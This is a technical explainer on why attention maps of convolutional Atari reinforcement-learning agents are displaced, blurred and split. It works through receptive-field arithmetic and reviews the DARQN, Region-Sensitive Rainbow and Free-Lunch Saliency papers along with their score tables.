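# How convolutional encoders in Atari agents displace, blur and split attention maps

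## From the Atari screen to an attention map

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, the agent, to choose actions that bring it reward. Atari 2600 games became a common testing ground after DeepMind's 2013 introduction of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned to play from the screen's pixels and the score. The output of such a network doesn't show why it moved left rather than right. Some researchers have therefore given the agent an attention layer that assigns a weight to each region of the picture. Drawn over the screen as bright and dark patches, these weights form an attention map, from which a viewer can try to work out what the agent was using.

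In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) describe maps in which the bright patch sits to one side of the enemy it seems to belong to, or in which several patches surround a single fuel tank. They attribute this to the encoder, the convolutional part of the network. The encoder turns the pixels into a small grid of features, in some agents only 7 × 7, and mixes neighbouring positions together in the process. The attention layer receives only this grid. Their explanation is plausible, but it covers two different faults. A program may draw the map in the wrong place, or the features may no longer hold the position at all. Telling these faults apart takes some knowledge of each step between screen and map.

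### Preparing the screen

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The game produces about 60 colour images a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. In *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, the blogger danieltakeshi (2016) followed thirty successive Breakout screens, half a second of play, through DQN's preprocessing steps. A program turns each image grey, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels and keeps only every fourth image. Because some games draw their moving figures only on every other screen, the program also combines each kept image with an adjacent one, using the larger of the two values at each pixel.

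The program then stacks the four latest kept images as one input. A single image of the ball does not reveal whether it is rising or falling; four of them do. The stack spans about a fifth of a second, and each new stack shares three of its four images with the one before. These settings have lasted. Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, which documents the standard software for Atari experiments, gives the same defaults: 84 × 84, grey, every fourth frame, stacks of four. (Some attention agents take one frame at a time, which matters because a stack can leave a moving object's trail in the map.)

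Shrinking the image already mixes some positions. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, does this by area averaging, so each new pixel is the mean of the patch it replaces, about 2.5 rows by 1.9 columns of the original. A small bright ball on a black background becomes a few greyish pixels. The image also shrinks more vertically than horizontally, so ten pixels in the small image correspond to 25 rows of the original screen but only 19 columns.

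### Convolution

The encoder's basic operation is convolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains the arithmetic. A small window of learned numbers slides across the image. At each stop, the network multiplies each number in the window by the pixel beneath it, and the sum of the products becomes one output value. The stride is the number of pixels between neighbouring stops. Padding is a border of zeros around the image that lets the window extend past the image's edge.

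An image can have several channels, each holding one value per position. A colour picture has three channels, and a frame stack has four. The window has separate numbers for each channel, and the network adds the results across channels, so the first layer already merges the four frames in a stack. A layer has many windows, and each produces one output channel. Every position in the output therefore holds a list of values, one per channel. In the encoder's final output, each position is a grid cell, and its list of values is a feature vector.

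With an input of i pixels along one side, a window of k, a stride of s and a padding of p on each edge, the output has

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

positions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. DQN's 2015 encoder has three layers without padding, with windows of 8, 4 and 3 pixels and strides of 4, 2 and 1. The 84 pixels of a side shrink to 20 positions, then 9, then 7.

The receptive field of a grid cell is the patch of input pixels that can influence that cell. It grows with each layer, since a window in the second layer spans several outputs of the first. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its size as one plus a sum over the layers, where each layer contributes its window size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. For the DQN encoder, this is 1 + 7 + (3 × 4) + (2 × 8) = 36 pixels. The strides multiply to 8, so the receptive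 fields of horizontally adjacent cells start 8 pixels apart and share 28 of their 36 columns.

A strip of twelve pixels, numbered 0 to 11, illustrates the effect of overlap. With a window 4 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the formula gives five cells, whose windows cover pixels 0–3, 2–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–11. A one-pixel ball on pixel 5 lies in the windows of cells 1 and 2 (also counting from 0), and both cells register it. With a stride of 4, the windows no longer overlap. There are three cells, covering pixels 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, and the ball lies in only one window.

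A wider ball can straddle a border between cells even without overlap. A ball two pixels wide has eleven possible positions on the strip. Without overlap, it falls in a single cell at nine of these positions and in two cells at the other two. With overlap, it falls in a single cell at only two positions and in two or three cells at the other nine.

### Pooling

Many encoders also pool the features by sliding a window over them and replacing the window's contents with one summary value. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, average pooling the mean, and sum pooling the total. Global pooling uses one window as large as the whole grid, so each channel shrinks to a single number.

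Dumoulin and Visin note that pooling makes a network insensitive to small shifts of the input. That is useful for recognising things and awkward for locating them. If max pooling takes the larger of two neighbouring values, a ball that registers at either position leaves the same output, and later layers cannot recover which it was from that channel. Convolution is gentler. One channel may respond to a ball at the left of the window and another to a ball at the right, in which case the feature vector still holds the position, even though all of it now belongs to one cell. (The preprocessing software also has a setting with the name "maxpool". It refers to the larger-of-two-frames step, which compares the same pixel at two moments and does not merge neighbouring pixels.)

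### Attention, upsampling and overlay

An early Atari agent with attention shows the usual recipe. In *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) feed a single 84 × 84 image to an encoder that returns a 7 × 7 grid, with 256 values in each cell. A small network gives each of the 49 cells a score, based on the cell's feature vector and on the agent's memory of the previous step. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

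weight of cell i = exp(score of cell i) / sum of exp(score) over all cells

The weights are positive and add up to one, so a cell can gain weight only if others lose it. Other designs use a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so many cells can be bright at once.

On the twelve-pixel strip with overlapping windows, suppose the two cells containing the ball score 2 and the other three score 0. Softmax gives the ball's cells about 0.42 each and the others about 0.06 each. With the three non-overlapping windows and the same scores, the one cell containing the ball gets 0.79.

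The agent multiplies each feature vector by its weight. Sorokin and colleagues then add the products into a single vector of 256 values, which goes to the part of the network that chooses the action. Pham and Cangelosi leave the weighted vectors in their places on the grid and pass them to further convolutions. Summing discards each vector's place on the grid, so the result contains the ball's position only if the feature vectors themselves encode it.

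To draw the attention map, a program must enlarge, or upsample, the 7 × 7 grid of weights to the size of the screen, which has thousands of pixels. The simplest way is to stretch the grid evenly. *Show, Attend and Tell (2015)*, on a system that writes captions for photographs, enlarges a 14 × 14 grid sixteenfold to cover a 224 × 224 image and then smooths it with a Gaussian filter. The soft glow in such pictures comes from the filter and doesn't show how sure the network was. Sorokin and colleagues instead send the weights back up through layers with the same structure as the encoder's. A transposed convolution, the standard operation for this, runs the window's connections in reverse and spreads each weight over the pixels of the cell's receptive field. With either method, the program then lays the enlarged map over the screen, usually darkening the unattended parts.

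### Displacement, blur and splitting

Displacement is the distance between where a weight is drawn and the pixels it depends on. Even stretching produces it whenever the receptive fields do not line up with equal slices of the picture. On the strip with overlapping windows, five cells stretched over twelve pixels get 2.4 pixels each:

| Cell | Pixels in its window | Centre of the window | Centre of the drawn patch | Displacement |
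| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0–3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 to the left |
| 1 | 2–5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 to the left |
| 2 | 4–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | none |
| 3 | 6–9 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 to the right |
| 4 | 8–11 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 to the right |

Positions are in pixels from the left edge of the strip. The drawing shifts weights outwards, most of all at the edges, where the error in the DQN encoder's 7 × 7 grid reaches a dozen pixels.

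Pham and Cangelosi give a general formula for a single unpadded convolution. Let W be the width of the picture, L the window, S the stride, m the number of the cell and l the position of a pixel within the window. With c = 1 + (S − L)/W, the displacement is

D = mS(1 − 1/c) + l(1 − S/(Lc)).

The distances in the table come from setting l to the middle of the window. A positive D means the patch is drawn too far left. For non-overlapping windows, S equals L, so c is 1 and both parts vanish.

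Their conclusion that displacement is unavoidable with a traditional convolutional encoder seems too strong. Adding one zero of padding at each end of the strip, while keeping the overlapping windows, gives six cells with windows centred at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Six equal slices of the strip have exactly the same centres, so the displacement disappears even though the windows still overlap. This sort of displacement is a drawing error, which a program can correct even without padding by drawing each weight at the centre of its cell's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the formulas for those centres.

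Blur is uncertainty about which pixels inside a receptive field an attention weight refers to. If cell 2 of the strip is bright, the ball may be on pixel 4, 5, 6 or 7, and redrawing the map can't narrow that down. The agent may still have the exact position, because the cell's feature vector can encode it even though the weight is only one number. Blur in the map is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has lost information.

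A receptive field of 36 × 36 pixels also overstates the blur. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that central pixels usually affect the cell far more than outer ones, because they reach it by more routes. The paper's proof that influence falls off in a bell curve applies to deep stacks of similar layers, whereas an Atari encoder may have only three layers. The counting argument still applies, since a pixel in the middle of a receptive field in the DQN encoder has 16 routes to the cell, compared with one for a pixel in the corner. Training can strengthen or weaken any of these routes, so the count only suggests what to expect in a particular agent.

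Splitting occurs when one object appears in several grid cells, each of which may receive attention. The ball on pixel 5 appeared in two cells, each at 0.42, which a viewer could mistake for two objects or one large one. Pham and Cangelosi call this the one-to-many problem. According to *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017), the number of cells that a pixel away from the edges feeds along each axis is the window size divided by the stride, rounded up or down depending on the pixel's position. Neither padding nor drawing each weight at its proper centre helps. However, the map may not split even when the features do, because the attention layer can learn to give more weight to one of the cells.

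### What a well-drawn map can still get wrong

A saliency map looks much like an attention map but is computed differently. It assigns importance to pixels by computing gradients (how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly) or by altering parts of the input and observing how the output changes. A gradient map is computed directly for the input pixels, so it doesn't need to be upsampled from the encoder's grid as an attention map does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates post-hoc explanations, produced after training, from intrinsic ones, where the policy is readable by design. Saliency maps are post-hoc. Attention maps fit neither class neatly, because the attention weights are part of the agent's computation but most of the network around them remains opaque.

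Each cell in an attention map contributes its weight times its feature vector, so a bright cell can contribute less than a dim one. A cell with weight 0.4 and a feature vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a cell with weight 0.1 and a feature vector of length 10 contributes one of length 1. Later layers may then ignore either contribution, so even a bright cell may not matter to the action. Whether a cell matters can also depend on the output. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes an agent with separate attention for choosing the action and for estimating how good the situation is, and the two produced different maps.

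The same work includes a test of whether the map matters, comparing the agent's game scores with normal attention and with the attended area inverted. If the inversion happens on the grid, errors in drawing the map do not affect the scores, so neither passing nor failing the test shows whether the patches are in the right place. For example, an agent could pass with every patch drawn a dozen pixels off.

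## The 7 × 7 maps of DARQN and Region-Sensitive Rainbow

With the 2015 DQN encoder, stretching an attention map evenly over the frame puts each cell's centre at most 12 pixels from the centre of the region it was computed from. Later attention agents reused this encoder. Sorokin and colleagues' Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network (DARQN) has more output channels, and Region-Sensitive Rainbow, from a few years later, adds one pixel of padding to the same three layers. The same calculation therefore applies to both agents. It uses only the window sizes and strides, so its results are not measurements from either paper.

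### Where the 49 cells lie

The three layers together give each cell a receptive field 36 pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart. If the cells are numbered from m = 0 to 6, left to right, the receptive field of cell m covers pixels 8m to 8m + 35 and is centred 8m + 18 pixels from the left edge. Stretching the map evenly over the 84-pixel frame gives each cell a patch 84 / 7 = 12 pixels wide, centred at 12m + 6. The drawn centre is therefore offset from the true centre by 4m − 12 pixels.

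| Cell | Receptive field | True centre | Drawn patch | Drawn centre | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0–35 | 18 | 0–11 | 6 | 12 to the left |
| 1 | 8–43 | 26 | 12–23 | 18 | 8 to the left |
| 2 | 16–51 | 34 | 24–35 | 30 | 4 to the left |
| 3 | 24–59 | 42 | 36–47 | 42 | none |
| 4 | 32–67 | 50 | 48–59 | 54 | 4 to the right |
| 5 | 40–75 | 58 | 60–71 | 66 | 8 to the right |
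| 6 | 48–83 | 66 | 72–83 | 78 | 12 to the right |

The same holds vertically, so the map is shifted outward in every direction. Twelve pixels in the small image correspond to 30 rows or about 23 columns on the original Atari screen, and a corner cell is off by both.

The table also shows how much the fields overlap. A pixel near the middle of the picture lies in 4 or 5 fields along each axis, and so in the fields of 16 to 25 of the 49 cells. Along each axis, only the eight pixels nearest each edge lie in just one field. A receptive field covers 18% of the picture, while the patch that represents it in a stretched map covers 2%.

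### Deriving the displacement formula

The formula of Pham and Cangelosi gives the same numbers. They state it for a single convolution and without a derivation, but it takes only a few steps. With a picture W pixels wide, a window L and a stride S, the number of cells is

N = (W − L)/S + 1 = (W + S − L)/S.

Setting c = 1 + (S − L)/W gives N = cW/S. When the N cells are stretched over W pixels, each cell covers W/N = S/c pixels.

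Now take a pixel at distance l from the left edge of window m. (The paper leaves l undefined, but this meaning makes the formula work.) Its true position is mS + l. In the drawing, the whole window shrinks to a patch of S/c pixels starting at mS/c, and the pixel keeps its relative place in it, at mS/c + (l/L)(S/c). True position minus drawn position is

D = mS(1 − 1/c) + l(1 − S/(Lc)).

Nothing in this depends on there being only one layer, provided the strides fit the picture exactly, as they do in the DQN encoder. Three layers with a combined window of 36 and a combined stride of 8 behave like one. Then c = 1 − 28/84 = 2/3, and

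D = −4m + 2l/3.

At the middle of the window, l is 18 and D is 12 − 4m. D has the opposite sign from the values in the table because it subtracts in the opposite order.

A drawing program has the value of m, so it can remove the displacement of the centres, but it doesn't have the value of l. Across any one window, D varies by 24 pixels, and in the middle cell it runs from −12 to 12 even though the centres coincide. This variation is blur, and redrawing doesn't remove it.

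The 12 pixels at the edge probably overstate the typical error, too. Suppose attention always went to the cell whose centre is nearest to the object. Cell 0 would then be bright for any object in the first 22 pixels. The average position of these objects would be 11, only 5 pixels from a patch drawn at 6. The largest such error would be 8 pixels, at cells 1 and 5. For an object right at the edge, the stretched patch at 6 would be closer than a patch drawn at the true centre of 18. Trained attention need not follow the nearest-centre rule, but moving every patch to the centre of its field corrects for the average position of all objects in that field, and the objects that attention picks out there may have a different average.

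### How much of the field matters

A 36-pixel field would be less of a problem if only its central pixels influenced the cell. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. In the simplest network they consider, every weight is one and there is no nonlinearity, so a pixel's influence equals the number of paths from it to the cell.

For the DQN encoder, the number of routes along one axis, in blocks of four pixels across the field, is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. The middle 12 pixels have half the routes. In two dimensions, the middle 12 × 12 square has a quarter of them, so even a perfectly centred patch of the usual size leaves out three quarters. Stretching the map moves a corner cell's patch to the outer corner of the field, where it contains only one sixteenth of the routes.

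The concentration is therefore modest. The standard deviation of this profile is 8.2 pixels, compared with 10.4 if all 36 pixels counted equally. Luo and colleagues get much stronger concentration in deep networks because the effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to it. Three layers are too few for the two to differ greatly. Their analysis of random weights gives the same profile for the variance of the influence, so the profile describes an untrained encoder fairly well. They also found that in some deep image networks the effective field starts small and grows during training. This is weak evidence about Atari encoders, but it gives no reason to expect a trained one to be much sharper than the count suggests.

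### A habit from image captioning

*Show, Attend and Tell*, whose attention mechanism Sorokin and colleagues cite as an inspiration, used the stretched overlay before these agents did. The same passage notes that the receptive fields of the paper's 14 × 14 cells are "highly overlapping", so the overlap was already known in 2015.

It also did little harm there. In the captioning network only the pooling layers shrink the picture, because the convolutions are padded. Four rounds of pooling reduce 224 pixels to 14 cells. The centres of the receptive fields are sixteen pixels apart, at 8, 24, 40 and so on, exactly where the centres of the stretched patches are. The captioning maps are blurred, perhaps severely, but away from the picture's borders they are not displaced.

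DQN's encoder has no padding, so the centres of its receptive fields are concentrated towards the middle of the picture, and the same recipe goes wrong. Overlap alone doesn't explain the difference, since the captioning network's fields also overlap heavily. The citations establish where the attention mechanism came from, but the account of how the recipe spread is a plausible guess.

### DARQN

Sorokin and colleagues made DARQN's published maps by running the attention weights back through encoder-like layers instead of following the recipe. Each weight therefore spreads over its cell's receptive field, and the displacement formula doesn't apply. A later agent, Free-Lunch Saliency, took this approach further.

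Drawing the maps this way makes them vague. If the windows in the drawing layers hold equal numbers (the paper doesn't give them), one bright cell becomes a soft mound 36 pixels wide. Two equally bright cells with one dim cell between them merge into a single mound that peaks over the dim cell. With two dim cells between them, they form a flat band, and separate peaks appear only when there are at least three. Such a map hides both splitting and the gap between two real objects. Pham and Cangelosi call DARQN's visualisation vague and blame the convolutional encoder, but a good part of the vagueness could come from the drawing.

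The agent has two versions. The soft version uses the weighted sum of all 49 feature vectors, while the hard version treats the weights as probabilities and draws one cell at random. A random draw has no gradient, so Sorokin and colleagues trained the hard version with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if the game then goes better than predicted. They started its encoder from the trained soft agent and used the soft sum at a random half of the time steps to steady the learning.

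Under hard attention, the agent samples one cell, and all the new information that reaches its decision at that step comes from that cell's field of 36 × 36 pixels. The agent's memory still carries over earlier information, and the attention weights depend on the whole screen. Under soft attention, every cell contributes, and the map shows only how much each one counts relative to the others.

Sorokin and colleagues compared both versions with DQN and with DRQN, an earlier agent that has the memory but no attention. The table gives each agent's best average score per game in any of 100 training periods of 50,000 steps each.

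| Game | DQN | DRQN | DARQN, hard | DARQN, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the soft agent did far better than the others. The hard agent never learned to surface for air. In Breakout, both versions failed. Sorokin and colleagues suspected they had trained the memory over too few steps at a time, so they raised the number from 4 to 10. Scores improved somewhat but stayed below DQN's.

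Another possible cause is the sum, which discards each vector's position on the grid even though the game depends on exactly where the ball is. The paper doesn't test this, and DRQN's score of 72 shows that much of the loss occurred before any attention layer was added.

An agent that plays badly can evidently still produce a sensible-looking attention map. In one of the paper's examples from Breakout, the soft agent's attention follows the path of the ball, but the agent scored 11 in that game.

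In the Seaquest example, attention is on the oxygen gauge, then on the submarine as it rises. This shift is large enough to see despite the blur. Sorokin and colleagues write that the agent also notices nearby enemies in the first image, but the enemies may just lie inside the same receptive fields as whatever drew the attention.

### Comparing a map with people's clicks

In *Learning to Predict Where to Look in Interactive Environments*, Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues (2016) added soft attention to the same encoder and checked the maps against human judgement. Three non-expert players practised five games, then watched recordings of the agent at five frames a second and clicked where they thought a player should look.

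One of the measures rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes its value at the click. A random map would score 0. The agent's maps averaged 1.33 in Breakout, 0.85 in Pong, 0.70 in Enduro, 0.57 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Phoenix. Mousavi and colleagues also tested two older programs that predict eye-catching spots from contrast, colour and motion alone. They report that the agent beat both programs in all five games, but in their table one of the programs scored 0.27 in Phoenix, higher than the agent.

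Unlike inverting attention on the grid, comparing the maps with people's clicks depends on how the maps are drawn. If a program draws the patch 12 pixels from the object, the map is probably dim at the click even though the agent used the right cell. The scores could therefore understate the agreement between agent and people, but it is impossible to tell by how much because the paper doesn't describe how the maps were enlarged from 7 × 7 to full size. Mousavi and colleagues attribute the weak results in Phoenix and Seaquest to short training, and they may well be right.

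They also describe the 49 weights as belonging to 49 regions that divide the frame. This is shorthand, but the overlay, made by stretching the 7 × 7 map over the frame, shows the weights as if it were literally true.

### Region-Sensitive Rainbow

Yang, Bai and colleagues rejected that shorthand in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2019). Their agent adds attention to Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements. The encoder takes a stack of four frames and returns the usual 7 × 7 grid with 64 values per cell. Two small layers then score each cell only from its own feature vector, so they don't widen the receptive field. They produce two scores per cell, which form two attention patterns over the grid. A softmax turns each pattern into weights, except in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, where Yang and colleagues used a sigmoid. The agent multiplies the grid by each pattern, adds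 the two results and passes on the resulting grid without summing over positions.

In Region-Sensitive Rainbow, Yang and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1 before applying the attention weights, so a bright cell can't contribute less than a dim one. In other agents it can, if its feature vector is short enough.

Multiplying one grid by two patterns and adding the results is the same as multiplying it once by the sum of the patterns. The patterns may well specialise during training, but the layers that choose the action receive only the combined weighting, which doesn't show how much each pattern contributed to a cell's weight.

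Yang and colleagues describe three ways of drawing a pattern.

1. Stretch the 7 × 7 weights over the screen. They call the localisation "highly inaccurate", because it assumes that each receptive field matches one square of a 7 × 7 division of the screen.
2. Take the cell with the highest score and compute the gradient of that score with respect to every input pixel. The absolute values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, form a soft mask over the last frame.
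3. Turn every non-zero value of that mask into 1. The result is a binary mask, with the selected part of the screen visible and the rest black.

They found that the two masks located essentially the same regions, and used the binary one for their analysis because it is easier to look at. They call the region it uncovers a gaze.

This is the displacement problem, which was described and treated several years before Pham and Cangelosi wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to address it. The extra pixel of padding hardly changes the errors. Stretching the map would still place this agent's patches anywhere from 11 pixels too far left to 13 pixels too far right. The gradient avoids these errors because it follows the connections back to the pixels that feed the cell. Yang and colleagues differentiate the score rather than the softmax weight because the weight depends on all 49 scores,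 so its gradient would spread over nearly the whole screen.

The agent also plays well. Yang and colleagues compared it with the published results for Rainbow and with their own re-run of Rainbow.

| Game | Rainbow, published | Rainbow, re-run | Region-Sensitive Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 16,850 | 17,657 | 26,722 |
| Breakout | 418 | 371 | 434 |
| Enduro | 2,126 | 2,284 | 2,329 |
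| Frostbite | 9,591 | 11,298 | 12,902 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,380 | 6,686 | 7,219 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 15,899 | 73,601 | 245,307 |
| Space Invaders | 18,789 | 3,001 | 19,670 |

Region-Sensitive Rainbow beat the re-run of Rainbow in seven games and tied in Pong, where the maximum score is 21. Its biggest gain over the re-run was 555% in Space Invaders, but it beat the published Rainbow score there by only 5%. In Seaquest, the re-run and published Rainbow scores differ by a factor of more than four. The three random seeds behind each figure seem to vary only the test games, not the training, so the smaller gains could be luck. Still, adding attention clearly didn't lower this agent's scores, whereas it did lower DARQN's score in Breakout.

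### What the masks can and can't pick out

In Enduro, a racing game, one gaze stays on the player's car. The other usually rests on some stretch of the road ahead, nearly always one with cars in it. Yang and colleagues describe several departures from this pattern:

- From about thirteen cars before the day's target, the second gaze leaves the road for the counter at the bottom of the screen.
- Once the target is met and flags replace the number, both gazes settle there and the agent stops driving.
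- Shortly before the next day begins, the agent speeds up again while one gaze rests on the mountains and the sky, whose colours indicate dawn.
- In fog, the second gaze drifts to empty fields beside the track, and the agent has more collisions.

In Ms. Pac-Man, one gaze again follows the player's character, while the other moves among ghosts, fruit and the exits of the tunnels that connect the two sides of the maze. When only one pellet is left, the second gaze stays on it.

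These readings would be more persuasive if the masks were smaller. Yang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a mask covers a large area and can't single out individual objects. The third way of drawing produces large masks because any pixel in the chosen cell's receptive field normally has some influence on the score, and the binary mask counts any influence as full influence. A pixel is left out only if every route from it passes through inactive units or its contributions cancel exactly. That should be uncommon with dozens of channels in each layer, though large areas of flat background might produce it.

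So the mask is close to the full 36-pixel square, which covers 90 rows by about 69 columns of the original screen. There are only 49 such squares. Someone who knew which cell had the highest score could draw nearly the same mask from the window sizes and strides, without computing a gradient.

Overlapping receptive fields make shifts in attention harder to interpret when the regions are close together. Enduro's sky and its counter are at opposite ends of the screen, and no receptive field reaches both, so a reported shift from one to the other is reliable. The same is true of opposite ends of a tunnel in Ms. Pac-Man. Yang and colleagues also report that the second gaze in Enduro moves between far, intermediate and near parts of the road. This is less reliable, because vertically adjacent fields share 28 of their 36 rows.

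The Region-Sensitive Rainbow paper remarks that the gaze on the player's car also monitors the closest other cars, but any square of that size around the car would include its neighbours. The same problem applies to the enemies near DARQN's oxygen gauge. The evidence for the last pellet is mixed. In two of the three example images, a ghost is beside or on top of the pellet, and the mask can't separate the two. The first image is better evidence because the pellet is on its own.

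The masks also omit information because each shows only the top-scoring cell of its pattern. An object in the middle of the screen lies in at least 16 cells, and if several of them get similar weights, the mask shows only one. This hides the splitting of the agent's attention across those cells, as well as any second object with almost as much weight.

A higher cut-off would shrink the squares, but not by much. If all the encoder's weights were equal, keeping only the pixels with at least half the peak influence would leave 46% of the square. With random weights, about 75% would remain, because routes partly cancel and influence grows only with the square root of their number. This fits the finding that the soft mask located much the same things as the binary one. Trained weights could narrow the area further on particular images, and the soft mask would show this.

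Yang and colleagues suggest combining grids of several resolutions, or using dilated convolutions, whose windows have gaps between the pixels they cover. Combining grids could help because cells from earlier layers have smaller receptive fields, 8 pixels wide after the first layer of this encoder and 20 after the second. Dilation is more doubtful because Luo and colleagues found that it enlarges the effective receptive field. It would let a designer reduce the strides and get a finer grid, with more possible positions for the mask, but each mask would be at least as large as before. Pham and Cangelosi instead removed the overlap from the layers before the attention, which makes both parts of their formula zero.

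## Free-Lunch Saliency: sharp maps against coarse maps

An encoder with smaller windows and strides would tie each attention weight to a smaller patch of the screen, but the agent might play worse. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained such an encoder alongside the standard one, and their experiment comes closest to measuring the trade-off between sharpness and score. The sharp version does play worse, as they concluded, but their results suggest that most of the loss comes from a summing step and not from the sharpness.

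### The attention module

The module, called Free-Lunch Saliency or FLS, sits between the last convolution and the layers that choose the action. It computes a score x for each grid cell and turns the score into a weight with the SoftPlus function:

weight = ln(1 + exp(x))

The weight is near zero for very negative scores and close to the score itself for large positive ones. The network then multiplies the cell's feature vector by this weight. Unlike softmax weights, these weights needn't add up to one. Nikulin and colleagues also tried dividing them by their sum, and reported that this hurt performance. The game score clearly fell in Ms. Pac-Man (from 5,421 to 3,409) and Seaquest (from 2,440 to 1,161), but it rose in Space Invaders, and the losses in the other games were small.

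A transposed convolution with a kernel of ones draws the map. It paints each cell's whole receptive field at a brightness proportional to the cell's weight and adds the brightnesses where fields overlap. With the standard encoder, each weight becomes a flat square 36 pixels wide that exactly covers the receptive field, so its centre is in the right place and the displacement disappears. The blur remains because all 1,296 pixels of the square get the same brightness, wherever the object is within it. Nikulin and colleagues describe the method as a compromise between stretching the grid and computing gradients, which they consider mathematically sounder but extremely noisy.

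Because the receptive fields overlap most in the middle of the screen, adding up the squares would give a map with a bright centre and dark corners even if the agent weighted all 49 cells equally. A viewer could easily mistake this for the agent concentrating on the middle. Dividing each pixel's brightness by the number of fields that cover it would solve the problem, but the published method doesn't do this.

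The square also shows only the pixels behind the feature vector, while the weight can depend on pixels outside it. The paper's parameter counts match a module made of two 3 × 3 convolutions. With that design, each weight would depend on a block of 5 × 5 cells, which spans up to 68 of the 84 pixels on a side, so a cell could be bright because of something outside its square. Using 1 × 1 convolutions would prevent this, and Nikulin and colleagues found that they made little difference to the scores.

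### Two encoders and a summing step

The Sparse version of the agent adds FLS to the standard encoder. The Dense version has an encoder with small receptive fields and strides, and therefore a much finer grid.

A fine grid needs many more connections to the next layer. The standard encoder passes 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 values to a layer of 512 units, which takes 1.6 million connections. A 42 × 42 grid, for example, with as many channels would take 58 million. To fit the Dense version into memory, Nikulin and colleagues had to sum the weighted feature vectors over the whole grid, which leaves one value per channel. They also trained a Sparse version with the same sum-pooling, so the performance lost to summing can be separated from the performance lost to small receptive fields.

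They trained every network on six games with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm), using five random seeds and 50 million steps per run. They then ran each trained model 8,192 times (512 evaluations in each of 16 parallel copies of the game, according to the project's code page, *free lunch saliency*). The table gives the average scores.

| Game | Baseline without attention | Sparse | Sparse, summed | Dense, summed |
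| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,832 | 5,094 | 1,918 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The Sparse version scored about as well as the baseline or better in every game, which is the free lunch of the title. Its lead in Space Invaders is weak evidence of an improvement, since the standard deviation there was 13,230, larger than the average itself. Breakout scores can't exceed 864, because the game has only two walls of bricks. When Nikulin and colleagues altered the game's memory so that new bricks kept appearing, no network's average rose by more than 8%, so the ceiling had little effect on the averages.

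Summing lowered the Sparse version's score by about half in Beam Rider and Seaquest, by 62% in Enduro and by 80% in Space Invaders. It lost less in Breakout (17%) and Ms. Pac-Man (20%).

The Dense version always sums, so the fair comparison is with the summed Sparse version. Dense scored 2% to 19% higher in four of the six games, but 16% lower in Space Invaders and 74% lower in Beam Rider. With this much variation between runs, the small differences in either direction could be due to chance. Only the Beam Rider result suggests that the sharper encoder itself lowers the score.

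Nikulin and colleagues also trained a copy of Region-Sensitive Rainbow's network with PPO, and it scored 583 in Beam Rider. Yang and colleagues had reported 26,722 for that network with the Rainbow algorithm. It has the standard window sizes and doesn't sum over the grid. A memoryless copy of DARQN scored 701. Since such different networks all scored below 900, the more likely explanation for the low scores is that something stops them from learning the game with PPO, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

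Still, small receptive fields evidently don't rule out a high score. When Nikulin and colleagues removed the nonlinearity just before the attention module from the Dense version, its average Seaquest score rose from 1,368 to 10,052, four times the Sparse version's. The standard deviation was 11,853, so some runs must have scored far higher than others. The same change lowered the average in the other five games.

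Making the maps sharper may greatly reduce the agent's performance, but these scores don't establish that it does. Testing this would require a Dense agent without the sum, which nobody has trained yet.

### Why summing loses position

A convolution applies the same filter at every position. If the ball in Breakout moves 8 pixels to the right, the standard encoder produces nearly the same feature vectors, shifted one cell to the right. Suppose one channel is 1 in the cell that contains the ball and 0 elsewhere. That channel's sum over all cells is 1 whether the ball is on the left or the right of the screen, although the paddle should move in a different direction in each case. Attention doesn't help if each attention weight depends only on what is in and around its cell, because the weight moves along with the ball.

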